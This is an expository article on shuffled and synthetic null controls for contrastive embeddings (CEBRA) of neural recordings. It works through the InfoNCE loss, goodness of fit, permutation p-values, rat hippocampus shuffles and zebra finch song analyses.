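# Shuffled and synthetic null controls for contrastive embeddings of neural activations

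## How contrastive embeddings are trained and what a null control tests

A contrastive embedding is a low-dimensional map of data, with perhaps three or eight dimensions, that a neural network learns from pairs of samples. Training moves the samples in positive pairs closer together and those in negative pairs farther apart. Neuroscientists make these maps from recordings of many neurons at once, and the procedure also works on the activations inside artificial neural networks. The maps often contain rings, clusters or smooth paths, which researchers take as evidence of how the neurons represent a place, a movement or a stimulus.

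Contrastive training can itself produce the shapes seen in an embedding. To find out how much of the structure comes from the neural recording, researchers run null controls. They apply the same training procedure to shuffled or synthetic data that lack the relation under study, then look at what structure remains. What a control can rule out depends on how the training works.

Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) introduced CEBRA, a well-known method of this kind, in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*.

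### From a recording to a map

The input is a matrix of neural activations with one row per sample and one column per unit. In a brain recording, a row is a short time bin, a column is a neuron or an electrode channel, and an entry is a spike count or a signal level. In an artificial network, a row might be one input. Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on recordings from the hippocampus of rats running along a track, with 48 to 120 neurons per rat. They used 25 ms bins, so a minute of running gives 2,400 rows.

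The encoder is the network that turns a window of consecutive rows into one point of the embedding, and the length of that window is its receptive field. For the rat data, the encoder has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the time axis. The first filter spans two bins and the other four span three each, which together give a receptive field of ten bins, or a quarter of a second. A last step usually rescales the output to length one, so that a three-dimensional CEBRA embedding lies on the surface of a ball.

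Each training step draws a reference sample, a matching positive sample and many negative samples. The negatives normally come from random points across the whole recording. The user chooses the rule for selecting positives, and this rule distinguishes CEBRA's three training modes.

Time-only training uses no labels, and the positive is the sample a fixed number of bins after the reference. Label-supervised training chooses positives by an external variable. If the label is discrete, such as running direction, the positive is any sample with the same value as the reference. If the label is continuous, such as position, CEBRA collects all the changes in the label over a fixed time offset, picks one at random, adds it to the reference's label and takes the sample whose label is closest to the sum. With an offset of ten bins, the positive is a moment when the rat was about as far from the reference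 position as it typically gets in a quarter of a second, possibly on a different lap. When given both kinds of label, CEBRA also requires the discrete one to match. Hybrid training minimises the time-only and label-supervised losses together. One hippocampus model used position and time together to train three of its five output dimensions and time alone to train the other two.

*Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a survey, classes CEBRA as a discriminative method, in contrast to generative methods, which model how the activity arises. CEBRA therefore cannot simulate a recording in which the effect of interest is absent, as a generative model can, and the researcher has to build the null data separately, by shuffling or by simulation.

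### The InfoNCE loss

CEBRA's training objective is a version of the InfoNCE loss, which measures how well the encoder tells the positive sample from the negatives:

$$L_n=\mathbb{E}\left[-\psi(x,y_+)+\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\psi(x,y_i)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the reference, $y_+$ the positive and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the negatives. The function $\psi$ passes two samples through the encoder and scores how similar the resulting points are. For points on a sphere, the score is their dot product divided by a constant $\tau$, the temperature, so it ranges from $-1/\tau$ for opposite points to $1/\tau$ for coinciding ones. The first term falls as the positive moves towards the reference. The second grows as negatives move towards the reference, and the closest ones contribute the most because of the exponential. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all these random draws.

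If the encoder sends every sample to the same point, $\psi$ is a constant $c$ and the loss is $-c+\log(ne^{c})=\log n$. This is the chance value, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Many papers use a slightly different formula. In *Node Embeddings via Neighbor Embeddings* (2025), for instance, the sum also includes the positive pair, so the loss is the negative log-probability of picking the right sample from the candidates and cannot fall below zero. CEBRA sums over negatives only, so its loss has no floor at zero. But because its points have unit length, $\psi$ stays between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$, and the loss cannot drop more than $2/\tau$ nats below chance, or 2 nats at a temperature of 1. Losses from runs at different temperatures are therefore hard to compare, and a control is poor if its temperature differs from that of the real run.

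### What the best possible encoder learns

In the supplement to *Learnable latent embeddings*, Schneider and colleagues work out how low the loss can go. Write $p(y|x)$ for the distribution from which the positives come, given the reference, and $q(y|x)$ for that of the negatives. With unlimited negatives, the loss measured from chance ($L_n-\log n$) becomes, for each reference,

$$\log\int q(y|x)\,e^{\psi(x,y)}\,dy-\int p(y|x)\,\psi(x,y)\,dy .$$

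Setting the derivative with respect to $\psi$ to zero gives a condition with a simple meaning: weighting the negatives by $e^{\psi}$ must reproduce the distribution of the positives. The solution is

$$\psi^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}+C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is any function of the reference alone. Putting this back into the loss leaves $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, averaged over references. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over positive pairs of the log of how much likelier the sample is as a positive than as a negative. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

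The best similarity score is a likelihood ratio, and any statistical difference between the activity in positives and negatives can lower the loss, whether or not it relates to behaviour or the brain. If the label has four equally common values and the activity reveals them perfectly, the positives come from one quarter of the recording and the negatives from all of it, so the divergence is $\log 4$, or 2 bits. An electrode that drifts slowly through the session also lowers the loss in time-only training, because the drift makes samples close in time more alike than random ones. Drift can also lower the loss in label-supervised training if the label changes slowly and rarely returns to an earlier value, because samples with the same label are then close in time.

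Preprocessing can have the same effect. For a set of monkey recordings, Schneider and colleagues used 1 ms bins, smoothed the activity with a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 40 ms, and set the time offset to ten bins, or 10 ms. When independent noise is smoothed this way, points 10 ms apart have a correlation of 0.98. The recordings surely contain more than smoothed noise, but the noise alone would provide plenty of structure for time-only training to learn. If the offset is smaller than the encoder's receptive field, the reference and the positive also share some of their input bins. The CEBRA user guide recommends an offset larger than the receptive field for time-only training.

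In the opposite case, the positives come from the same distribution as the negatives, whatever the reference. The log of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents, so the second term of the loss is at least $\log n$ plus the mean similarity. The first term is minus the mean similarity, so the total is at least $\log n$, and no encoder can beat chance on fresh pairs. The user guide accordingly states that the embedding will collapse if the data do not encode the labels, and it recommends checking for collapse as a way to rule labels out.

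An encoder trained on shuffled labels can still score above chance on its training samples. The recording is finite, so a large enough encoder can memorise which samples happen to share a label without learning anything that holds for fresh data. The amount of memorisation depends on the size of the encoder, the length of the recording and the number of training steps. A formula for the ideal loss doesn't help estimate it, so one has to measure it by training on null data.

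### Goodness of fit in bits

Raw losses are awkward to read because the chance value depends on the number of negatives. Goodness of fit removes this dependence by measuring how far the loss falls below chance and converting nats to bits:

$$G=\frac{\ln n-L_n}{\ln 2}$$

Zero means that the encoder learned nothing. (Schneider and colleagues originally defined goodness of fit as $L_n-\log n$, for which lower is better. The software's documentation, CEBRA's *Metrics*, reverses the sign, so higher is better.)

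According to the user guide, all the models in the 2023 paper used a batch size of $n=512$, for which the chance loss is $\ln 512=6.238$ nats. A trained encoder with a loss of 4.066 nats is 2.172 nats below chance, or about 3.13 bits (dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$). A perfectly readable label with nine equally common values would yield about the same amount, since $2^{3.13}$ is roughly 8.8. *Dyadic Neural Dynamics* (2025), which uses two-person EEG recordings, reports 3.131 bits for one of its embeddings and 0 for those trained on shuffled labels or shuffled signals.

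The conversion also shows why the user guide's rule of thumb, that a well-trained model should have a loss below about 6.1, is weak. A loss of 6.1 is only 0.2 bits better than chance with 512 negatives and 1.2 bits better with 1,024. With 200 negatives, the batch size in one of the guide's code examples, chance is 5.3 nats, so a completely collapsed embedding would meet this threshold.

An encoder that has learned nothing can map all the points to one place, which gives a goodness of fit of exactly zero, or scatter them evenly over the sphere, which gives a value near zero. For an even scatter in three dimensions at temperature 1, the formula itself gives about −0.23 bits, although the CEBRA documentation attributes negative values to numerical effects.

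A goodness of fit of 3.13 bits may reflect position, slow drift or memorised samples. The value alone does not show which, so interpreting it requires a comparison.

### The refit null

A refit null is a control in which the researcher trains a new encoder from scratch on each shuffled or synthetic dataset. Shuffling the labels only after training, or passing shuffled data through the finished encoder, takes less compute but doesn't test whether training created the structure in the embedding.

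The reasoning comes from an older literature on surrogate data, which are artificial data that keep chosen statistics of a recording but lack the structure under test. Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, describe the aim as finding the least interesting explanation that the data cannot rule out. Researchers first state that explanation as a hypothesis, such as "the rat's position has nothing to do with this activity" or "activity and position both change slowly, and that is all they have in common". The null data should preserve everything the hypothesis allows for and otherwise be as random as possible.

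| Null data | What they keep | What they destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Label shuffle (permute the labels across samples) | The activity and its order in time; how often each label occurs | The link between labels and activity; the smoothness of the labels |
| Time shuffle (permute the order of the neural samples) | The pattern across units within each sample | The smoothness of the activity; its link to anything else that unfolds in time |
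| Block-preserving null (for example, slide the labels along the recording by a random amount) | The smoothness of the labels and of the activity | The alignment of the two |
| Surrogate data (simulate from chosen statistics) | The chosen statistics | Any other structure |

Shuffling a continuous label also changes how CEBRA picks positives. CEBRA picks them using the label's typical changes over the time offset, and a shuffle replaces those small steps with jumps across the whole range. The null run then has a different pairing rule as well as a broken link between labels and neural activity, and both may contribute to its poor fit. Circularly shifting the labels preserves the steps, except where the end of the recording meets the beginning.

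Null data of any kind must go through the same pipeline as the real data, including every choice the researcher made by looking at results. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of multi-region recordings, gives CEBRA 100 tuning trials for each session and task, and the tuning also picks the training mode. This is a sensible way to get a strong baseline for decoding. But comparing the best of 100 such trials on real data with null runs of one trial each would favor the real data even if there were no effect. If the trials were independent, the best of 100 would exceed the 95th percentile of single null runs 99.4% of the time. Real tuning trials resemble each other, so the true rate is lower, but probably still too high. A fair null control repeats the search on every null dataset, so 19 null datasets with 100 trials each require 1,900 extra training runs.

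Some of the selection is hard to automate. The user guide suggests sweeping over architectures, time offsets and output dimensions and tells users that they want to see clear structure in the 3D plot. A researcher who follows this advice has selected for structure by eye, and an honest null would need someone to search just as hard for structure in shuffled data. (To its credit, the guide does ask for validation splits and shuffle controls alongside the tuning.)

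The comparison should use a single statistic, fixed in advance, such as goodness of fit, decoding accuracy or the persistence of a ring. Schreiber and Schmitz warn that tuning the statistic on the data, even informally, makes a fair comparison with surrogates impossible. They suggest choosing the statistic on one dataset and running the test on another.

### From null runs to a p-value

Suppose there are $K$ null runs, and in $b$ of them the statistic matches or beats the real one. The p-value is

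$$p=\frac{1+b}{K+1}.$$

The added ones count the real dataset as a member of its own comparison group. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the real run is equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ runs, so it ranks first with probability $1/(K+1)$. That probability is 0.05 with 19 null runs and 0.053 with 18, so at least 19 refits are needed to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With 19, the real run must beat them all, because a single null run that does as well raises the p-value to 0.10. With 99, up to four null runs can match or beat the real run without pushing the p-value above 0.05. Schreiber and Schmitz give the same minimum of 19 for a one-sided test and 39 for a two-sided one.

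Calculating the p-value as $b/K$ instead rejects true null hypotheses too often, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. By their formula, a test with 20 null runs and a nominal level of 0.05 has a real error rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. The problem grows with the number of tests. In their example, 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each give about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and corrections for multiple testing leave those values at zero. Screening many labels or brain areas with a few dozen refits each creates a similar problem.

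Each null run here uses a new null dataset. Training ten times from different random starting weights on one shuffled dataset shows how much training varies, but it counts as only one null run. Schneider and colleagues used a refit null to decide which loops in their hippocampus embedding were real. They trained 500 encoders on shuffled labels and set the threshold in each dimension at the lifetime of the longest-lived feature. A feature specified in advance that outlasts every feature from all 500 encoders has a p-value of 1/501, about 0.002.

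The formula holds under conditions that Hemerik and Goeman (2014) set out in *Exact testing with random permutations*. They point out that Phipson and Smyth's proof is incomplete because it ignores the structure of the set of shuffles. The set must form a group, which means that it includes leaving the labels unchanged, it includes the inverse of every shuffle in it, and applying any two of its shuffles in succession gives a shuffle that is also in the set. The set of all permutations is a group, and so is the set of all circular shifts, in which labels pushed off the end of the recording re-enter at the start. Excluding short shifts is a sensible precaution because they barely change the alignment, but the remaining shifts don't form a group, since two long shifts can add up to a short one, and the p-value is then approximate.

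The other condition, that shuffling must leave the distribution of the data unchanged if the null hypothesis is true, is harder to meet in neural data. Permuting single samples meets it only if the order of the samples carries no information, but in a recording with 25 ms bins, the order does carry information. Circular shifts require only that the statistics of the recording stay roughly constant over the session, which a drifting electrode would violate.

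### Three questions for an embedding

A small p-value rejects the hypothesis used to construct the null data. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) warns that the alternative to a null hypothesis is usually very broad, so a rejection can have many different causes. Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove it, because the statistic may be too weak to detect an effect that is present. For contrastive embeddings, a phrase like "better than shuffled" combines three questions that are useful to separate.

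A label shuffle or a time shuffle tests whether there is any dependence at all. If the real data do no better than the shuffled data, there is little reason to discuss the shape of the embedding. If they do better, something in the data departs from independent, unordered samples, which is easy for a time series to do. Schreiber and Schmitz remark that independence is not an interesting null hypothesis for most time-series problems.

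Testing whether the dependence is more than smoothness requires null data as smooth as the real data, either from a block-preserving null or from surrogate data with the same autocorrelation. This test matters most in time-only training, where smoothness is what distinguishes positives from negatives. The encoder can learn something even from random walks, which contain no task or behaviour.

An encoder can learn a dependence that is real in one stretch of the recording but absent from the next, so testing whether it generalises requires scoring data that was not used in training. The user guide's quick-start example does this for goodness of fit, training on the first 80% of the samples and scoring the last 20%. Held-out decoding follows the same principle, predicting a variable from embeddings of data that was not used to train either the encoder or the decoder. The guide warns against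 decoding labels from an embedding trained on those labels, and tells users of label-supervised and hybrid training to split the original data first.

The train-test split also affects decoding scores. Two of the guide's decoding examples use a standard function that by default assigns individual samples to the training and test sets at random. When 80% of the samples go to training, about 96% of the test samples have an immediate neighbour in the training set, 25 ms away in the rat data. A nearest-neighbour decoder can then score well by finding that neighbour, even if the embedding carries no information about behaviour on other laps. Holding out whole laps or long contiguous stretches largely prevents this. The null runs need the same split, with both the encoder and the decoder retrained on the training part of each null dataset.

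## Shuffled labels in rat hippocampus recordings

Schneider and colleagues tested whether activity in the rat hippocampus reflects the animal's position and running direction by training encoders on real and shuffled labels. They compared the encoders' loss, position decoding accuracy and embedding topology. With shuffled labels, the loss was much higher, position could not be decoded usefully, and the embedding was a formless cloud instead of a ring. This leaves little doubt that the labels and the activity are related. It is weaker evidence about why the embedding is a ring, because the labels helped to shape it.

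### The recordings and the shuffle

Grosmark and Buzsáki made the recordings in CA1, a region of the hippocampus. Each of the four rats ran back and forth on a 1.6 m track, with a water reward at each end. The label for each 25 ms bin consists of the rat's position and two binary values that mark rightward and leftward running.

For a set of tests on a rat with 120 recorded neurons, a figure legend in *Learnable latent embeddings* says that Schneider and colleagues permuted all the samples of the label over time. Each time bin therefore gets the label of a random bin. If the rat spent equal time at all positions, its position in the shuffled labels would jump by an average of 53 cm every 25 ms.

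The jumps also affect how CEBRA chooses positives, because it now adds the difference between two random positions to the reference's position. If positions are spread evenly along the track, the sum falls beyond either end a third of the time. CEBRA then takes the nearest sample, which is the one with the most extreme label at that end. CEBRA's user guide describes another sampling mode, "delta", which draws positives from a Gaussian of fixed width around the reference's label. Shuffling the labels in that mode would leave that width unchanged.

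For the topology comparison, Schneider and colleagues trained 500 encoders on shuffled labels at each output dimension. For the loss and decoding comparisons, they report a single result per shuffled label set and don't state the number of runs. One null run cannot produce a p-value below 0.5, but the gaps are so large that more runs would probably not change the conclusion.

### The loss

Schneider and colleagues trained three-dimensional encoders on position, direction and velocity, alone and in pairs, and repeated this with shuffled versions of the labels. The loss was lowest when they paired position with either direction or velocity. With shuffled labels, the loss converged to considerably higher values. Eight-dimensional embeddings gave the same pattern.

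The loss axis on the published plot is marked only from 5.6 to 6.2 nats. Chance is 6.24 nats at the paper's batch size of 512, and a three-dimensional embedding at a temperature of 1 cannot get far below it. If all the points lay evenly on a perfect ring and every positive coincided with its reference, the loss would be $\log 512-1+\log I_0(1)\approx 5.47$, where the Bessel function value $I_0(1)$ is the average of $e^{\cos\theta}$ around the circle. A loss near 5.6 would therefore be most of the way from chance to the loss of a perfect ring.

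The best achievable loss also depends on the label. An encoder trained on direction alone could put all the leftward samples at one pole of the sphere and all the rightward ones at the other, for a loss of about 5.67. Because direction has only two values, this loss is poor compared with that of position and direction together, even if the neurons encode direction perfectly. Part of the advantage of position plus direction comes from its being a richer label, although Schneider and colleagues may well be right to conclude from the losses that it is the most informative one. Comparing each label with its own shuffle doesn't correct for the difference in richness, because every shuffled label should be near chance, however rich it is.

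These are also training losses, so an encoder could lower them by memorising labels, a problem that becomes serious in the macaque recordings discussed later. The decoding comparison is less vulnerable to this problem.

### Decoding the rat's position

For decoding, Schneider and colleagues treated each round trip as a trial and divided the trials into training, validation and test sets in a three-fold nested cross-validation. They tuned the decoder on one set of trips, scored it on another, and rotated the sets. The decoder averages the positions of the $k$ training samples closest to a test sample in the embedding, with $k$ chosen from 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Because the test set consists of whole round trips, the decoder cannot do well just by finding a training sample from 25 ms earlier.

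Shuffling the position and direction labels lowered the R² from 73.35% to −49.90% and raised the median error from 5.8 cm to 44.7 cm.

A negative R² looks like a mistake, since the name suggests a square. The definition here is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_t$ is the true position, $\hat y_t$ the decoded one and $\bar y$ the mean position. A decoder that always answers with the mean scores zero, and there is no lower limit. A score of −49.90% means that the squared error was about 1.5 times as large as that of the constant answer.

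Nearest-neighbour decoders do worse than a constant prediction when the embedding is uninformative, because their predictions vary without tracking the true position. If the $k$ neighbours are unrelated to the true position and to each other, the expected R² is $-1/k$, which is −100% for one neighbour and −25% for four. Neighbours from adjacent time bins count as fewer than $k$ independent guesses, which lowers the expected R² further. A score of −50% is therefore ordinary for such a decoder when the embedding is uninformative.

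The shuffled median error of 44.7 cm fits this reading. On an evenly covered track, always guessing the middle gives a median error of 40 cm, and guessing a random position gives 47 cm.

The real result is more uneven than a median of 5.8 cm suggests. If the R² refers to position alone, a value of 73% on an evenly covered track corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 24 cm, so the decoder is usually within a few centimetres and sometimes badly wrong. (When they tuned the decoder, Schneider and colleagues calculated R² over position and direction together. If the published R² does the same, errors in direction also lower it.)

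It is also unclear which embedding produced the numbers. The preprint, *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2022), reports the same four numbers for a 32-dimensional embedding, but the journal version reports them for a three-dimensional one. The contrast with the shuffle is just as large either way, but a 32-dimensional embedding can carry much more information than the ring in the figures.

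Both encoders received the same intact activity, so information about position was available to both. The 44.7 cm error shows how little of that information remains after training on the wrong labels. It does not estimate how much would remain after training without labels. Time-only training or principal component analysis, a standard linear method, is a better baseline for that, and Schneider and colleagues report both.

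Testing on held-out trips also rules out slow drift as the explanation, which the shuffle cannot do. The rats pass every position on every trip, so a signal that tracks only the time since the session began would hardly help locate a rat on an unseen trip.

A smoother null would still be a harder test. Sliding all the labels along the recording together is risky because the trips resemble each other, so a shift of about one round trip could nearly realign the labels. Sliding them by a different random amount within each trip would avoid this. Each trip starts and ends at the same end of the track, so the position labels would wrap around with almost no jump.

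### A ring and a covered sphere

For the third comparison, Schneider and colleagues computed Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids, in that order. A ring is one piece with one loop and no void, so its Betti numbers are (1,1,0). The surface of a ball is one piece with one void inside, so its Betti numbers are (1,0,1). Closed curves drawn on the ball don't count as loops because they can shrink to a point.

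An embedding is a set of separate points, so counting its loops requires a way to join them. Persistent cohomology does this by placing a small ball around each point and growing all the balls. A loop appears when the balls form a closed chain around a gap and disappears when they fill the gap. Loops that last over a wide range of radii reflect the embedding's overall shape, while brief ones reflect the accidental spacing of points. Schneider and colleagues applied this method to 1,000 randomly chosen points from each embedding and used the shuffled runs to decide how long a feature must last to count.

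Embeddings trained with real labels had Betti numbers of (1,1,0), consistent with a loop, at three, eight and sixteen output dimensions. The embedding trained with shuffled labels had (1,0,1). Schneider and colleagues used the loop to assign an angle to each point, and these angles followed the rat's position and direction around the track.

CEBRA normalises its output, so the points always lie on a sphere, though they need not cover all of it. When the labels are unrelated to the activity, positives come from all over the embedding, much as negatives do. If the points already cover the sphere evenly, the pull of the positives and the push of the negatives each cancel out, so no force gathers the points into a curve. Schneider and colleagues add that a randomly initialised network scatters the points to begin with. The pattern (1,0,1) is specific to three-dimensional outputs, however. An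 eight-dimensional output lies on a seven-dimensional sphere, whose hole is also seven-dimensional. Schneider and colleagues' analysis stopped at two-dimensional voids, so an even scatter on that sphere would appear as (1,0,0).

The threshold is less strict than 500 refits might suggest. Points scattered evenly over a sphere leave only small gaps, so loops in the shuffled embeddings have short lifetimes and set a low threshold. Almost any embedding that concentrates its points along a closed curve, or leaves a large hole, will exceed it. The test therefore convincingly rejects an even scatter, but it does not rule out other ways a ring could arise.

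The rule also cannot explain the void in (1,0,1). The threshold is the longest lifespan among the shuffled runs, so a shuffled embedding can hardly exceed it. Schneider and colleagues must have identified that void by some other criterion, perhaps its prominence in the plot or the known topology of a sphere.

### Shuffled video features in the visual cortex

The same paper contains a second shuffle with a different design. Mice watched a 30-second film ten times while researchers recorded from their visual cortex. Schneider and colleagues labeled the recordings with features of each frame computed by DINO, a neural network trained on images. They then decoded which frame the mouse was watching and counted an answer as correct if it fell within one second of the true frame. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

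With real features, decoding of the held-out final showing exceeded 95% in the best case, which used Neuropixels recordings (from probes with many electrodes) pooled across mice. The features already change smoothly from frame to frame, so Schneider and colleagues ran a control to check whether the features themselves explained this performance. They shuffled the order of the features within a showing, using four individual mice with 337 to 475 neurons each. Decoding was poor, and they concluded that the features themselves did not drive the performance.

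This control used the same shuffled order for all ten showings, according to its legend, which changes the hypothesis under test. Each frame is paired with a different frame's feature vector, and the pairing stays the same each time the film plays. The labels and the activity therefore remain related, because anyone who could identify the frame from the activity could look up its shuffled label. The shuffle does destroy the tendency of neighbouring frames to have similar features.

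Poor decoding therefore cannot mean that the shuffled labels were independent of the activity. It suggests that CEBRA needs labels that are similar when the activity is similar, or at least labels that change smoothly. The shuffle removes both properties and turns the small label changes that CEBRA uses to pick positives into large jumps. To test for dependence alone, one could shift the features in time by a different random amount in each showing of the film. This would break their link to the frames but keep them smooth, except for one jump where the end of the film meets the beginning.

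### How much of the ring comes from the labels

The rat runs out along the track, turns, runs back and turns again, so its position and running direction together trace a closed loop. Label-supervised training pulls together samples with similar positions and, almost always, the same direction. An encoder that only reproduced the labels would produce one strand for each direction, and the strands should join at the ends, where the activity passes continuously through the turn. The embedding would then be a ring even if the neurons' own code for place was tangled, as long as the encoder could untangle it.

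The supplement to *Learnable latent embeddings* contains a theorem that, under certain conditions, the best encoder recovers the label up to an affine map (a combination of stretching, rotating and shifting). The theorem assumes that the activity fully determines the label, that the labels cover a sphere evenly, and that the rule for choosing positives matches the similarity score. The rat data meet these conditions only loosely, but the theorem shows that label-supervised training pushes the embedding toward a copy of the label. Schneider and colleagues present this as a strength, and for decoding it is one. For a claim about the geometry of the neural code, however, it means that the labels supplied for training largely determined the embedding's shape.

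The label shuffle removes the circuit from the labels and breaks their link to the activity in one step, so the ring's disappearance doesn't show which of the two gave it its shape. A control modelled on the video shuffle would separate them better. It would divide the track into short stretches, permute them once and apply the same permutation on every trip, with positives drawn at a fixed label distance. Each place would still have a unique label, but neighbouring labels would no longer belong to neighbouring places. If training still produced a clean ring, now in the scrambled order, the labels could evidently impose that shape on their own.

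Schneider and colleagues make the good counterpoint that time-only training also produces a ring. That encoder never receives position or direction, so those labels cannot have created the ring. The researchers take this as a sign that time-only training captured the main structure of the activity independently of any label.

The reply is persuasive because the data could have produced a shape other than a ring. If the neurons responded to each place in the same way in both directions, the return run would retrace the outward run through the embedding, giving an open line with Betti numbers (1,0,0). A ring that follows the track suggests that the activity differs between the two directions and comes back to roughly the same state on each trip. This agrees with the finding that many place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations, prefer one running direction on a linear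 track.

The time-only ring has no null control of its own. Shuffling the labels doesn't affect an encoder that doesn't use them, so passing a threshold from label-shuffled runs only shows that the ring is more persistent than loops among points scattered over a sphere. The training settings may also differ. In the paper's comparison of methods, the label-supervised rat models used a temperature of 1 and 10,000 training steps, while the time-only models used 2.25 and 4,000. A proper control would train time-only encoders on surrogate data as smooth as the recording, because time-only training can produce smooth paths from data with no task, as the later section on random walks explains. The match with the track is harder to produce this way than the loop, so it is stronger evidence.

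### When unrelated labels make an embedding collapse

CEBRA's user guide states that an embedding collapses if the data do not encode its labels, and the mathematics supports a version of this rule. When positives and negatives have the same distribution, the best similarity score $\psi(x,y)$ depends only on the reference $x$. Because a point's similarity to itself is always $1/\tau$, the maximum, the score must equal $1/\tau$ for every pair, so all the points must coincide.

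The shuffled rat embeddings spread over a sphere instead of collapsing to a single point. An even spread has a slightly higher loss than a single point, so it isn't the optimum. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that regular training typically does not reach the single-point solution, because the random initial network starts with scattered points. They prove that the loss is convex when the similarity score is treated as a free function, but training adjusts the weights of a network, and the loss is not guaranteed to be convex in those weights. In practice, "collapse" has to mean a goodness of fit near zero, whether the points sit in one place or spread out.

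Even in this looser sense, the rule holds only if the encoder cannot memorise the labels or the score comes from fresh data. Positives must also have the same distribution as negatives for every reference sample. This second condition fails for a label that the neurons do not encode but that happens to change slowly alongside drift in the recording. It also fails slightly for the shuffled position labels, because the few samples with extreme labels may make up as much as a third of the positives. An encoder that memorised those samples could score slightly better than chance.

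The guide recommends more training iterations when an embedding looks "cloud-like". The paper associates the same appearance with unrelated labels, so a cloud could indicate either unfinished training or an unrelated label. If the label is unrelated, training longer gives the encoder more time to memorise it, and structure may eventually appear.

Using collapse to rule out a label is even riskier, because an encoder can fail on a label that the neurons do encode if the network is too small, the time offset is badly chosen or the recording is too short. In the rat data, position can serve as a check because it is known to work. If an encoder recovers position on held-out trips but, with the same settings, does no better with the candidate label than with shifted copies of it, that is some evidence that the neurons don't encode the candidate label.

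## Shuffling syllables or single samples in zebra finch song

In the rat experiment, shuffling gave each time bin the label of a random bin. *neuro2voc* (Gao, 2024), a master's thesis on decoding zebra finch song, uses "shuffled" for two operations. One reduced syllable classification to the level of a constant guess, while the other left it at 64%, apparently because it reordered the song but kept each label with its own neural activity.

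### One bird and five kinds of training

The recordings come from one bird, in three sessions totaling 214 minutes. Gao used 75 units from a Neuropixels probe, most of them at the depth of LMAN, a forebrain nucleus in the circuit that controls song learning and variability. The CEBRA analysis covered only the periods of singing, which Gao divided into 10 ms bins. This gave 53,792 samples, or about nine minutes of song. Each sample has one of seven syllable labels, numbered 2 to 8.

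Gao trained three-dimensional embeddings in five ways: by time only, by syllable label, by label after a shuffle "on a label level", by label after a shuffle "on a sample level", and in hybrid mode. Each was run at "offsets" of 1, 10 and 20 bins. Three standard classifiers (a support vector machine, a random forest and XGBoost) then had to name the syllable from a single point of the embedding. These are the best accuracies among the three classifiers:

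| Training | Offset 1 | Offset 10 | Offset 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 27.4% | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| Labels, natural order | 36.2% | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| Labels, shuffle on a label level | 36.3% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Labels, shuffle on a sample level | 25.6% | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.0% | 29.3% | 27.0% |

The seven syllables fill very different numbers of bins, so a score of 27% is closer to chance than a comparison with one in seven, or about 14%, would suggest. Gao writes that syllables 3, 5 and 7 make up 80% of the data, but their share is 69% in the label counts plotted for the CEBRA analysis. In those counts, syllable 7 alone fills 24.9% of the bins, so a classifier that always answers "7" scores 24.9%. The sample-level shuffle and time-only training both score close to that.

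### Which shuffle detaches the labels

The phrase "shuffled on a label level" could mean at least three things. Gao may have moved whole syllables, with their activity and labels, to new places in the recording. Gao may instead have left the activity in place and shuffled the labels among the syllables, or renamed each syllable type consistently, so that, for example, every 3 became a 5.

The offset-1 column helps to decide between them. If the encoder reads a single bin and positives only have to share a label, the order of the bins has no effect on training. Moving whole syllables should therefore leave accuracy unchanged, while randomly reassigning the labels should lower it to about 25%. Accuracy was 36.2% before the shuffle and 36.3% after it, and the two weaker classifiers also differed by only 0.1 points, so the labels must have stayed with their activity.

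Renaming the syllable types should have no effect at any offset, since only the equality of two labels matters. The shuffle leaves the offset-1 result unchanged but lowers the results at the larger offsets by 6.4 and 11.5 points. This leaves the first reading, which also fits Gao's description of shuffling the syllables before joining the pieces, to break the natural sequence of song.

The same column shows that the sample-level shuffle differs in kind from the syllable-level shuffle. If Gao had moved single bins together with their labels, a single-bin encoder would still have reached 36%. It reached 25.6%, so this shuffle must have separated labels from activity. It does the same thing as the label shuffle in the rat experiment, so it is a proper null for the claim that the activity carries information about syllables.

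A reader who confuses the two kinds of shuffling would misread Gao's best result from short sequences of embedding points. That result, 81.8%, comes from what the thesis calls "behavior models with shuffled labels". If the reader took these models for a null control, they would conclude that CEBRA can classify syllables from meaningless labels. One of the loss plots is titled "Shuffled Models", which could refer to either operation.

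### Song order and the encoder's window

Gao describes the offset as the time between the two samples of a positive pair. With syllable labels, the offset should have no effect, because any two samples of the same syllable can form a positive pair. According to the CEBRA model reference, time offsets only take effect when sampling depends on time or on changes in a label. Yet accuracy more than doubles from offset 1 to offset 20.

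The encoder's receptive field is a more likely cause. CEBRA's *Models and Criteria* lists encoders whose names also contain "offset", followed by the number of bins they read. If Gao switched encoders between columns, the windows were 10, 100 and about 200 ms long. The syllables last between 60 and 224 ms, so the longest window often includes parts of neighbouring syllables.

*A deep learning approach for the analysis of birdsong* explains that a zebra finch repeats a motif of 3 to 10 syllable types in a stereotyped order, so in natural song, activity from the previous syllable helps to identify the current one. After reordering, the same part of the window contains activity from a random syllable. The loss from reordering should therefore grow with the window, and it does, from nothing at one bin to 6.4 points at ten and 11.5 at twenty. Widening the window from ten bins to twenty adds 5.3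 points in natural order but only 0.2 after reordering.

Reordering syllables therefore estimates how much the surrounding song contributes to the classification. It does not test whether the neurons encode syllables, because it preserves the relation between neural activity and syllables.

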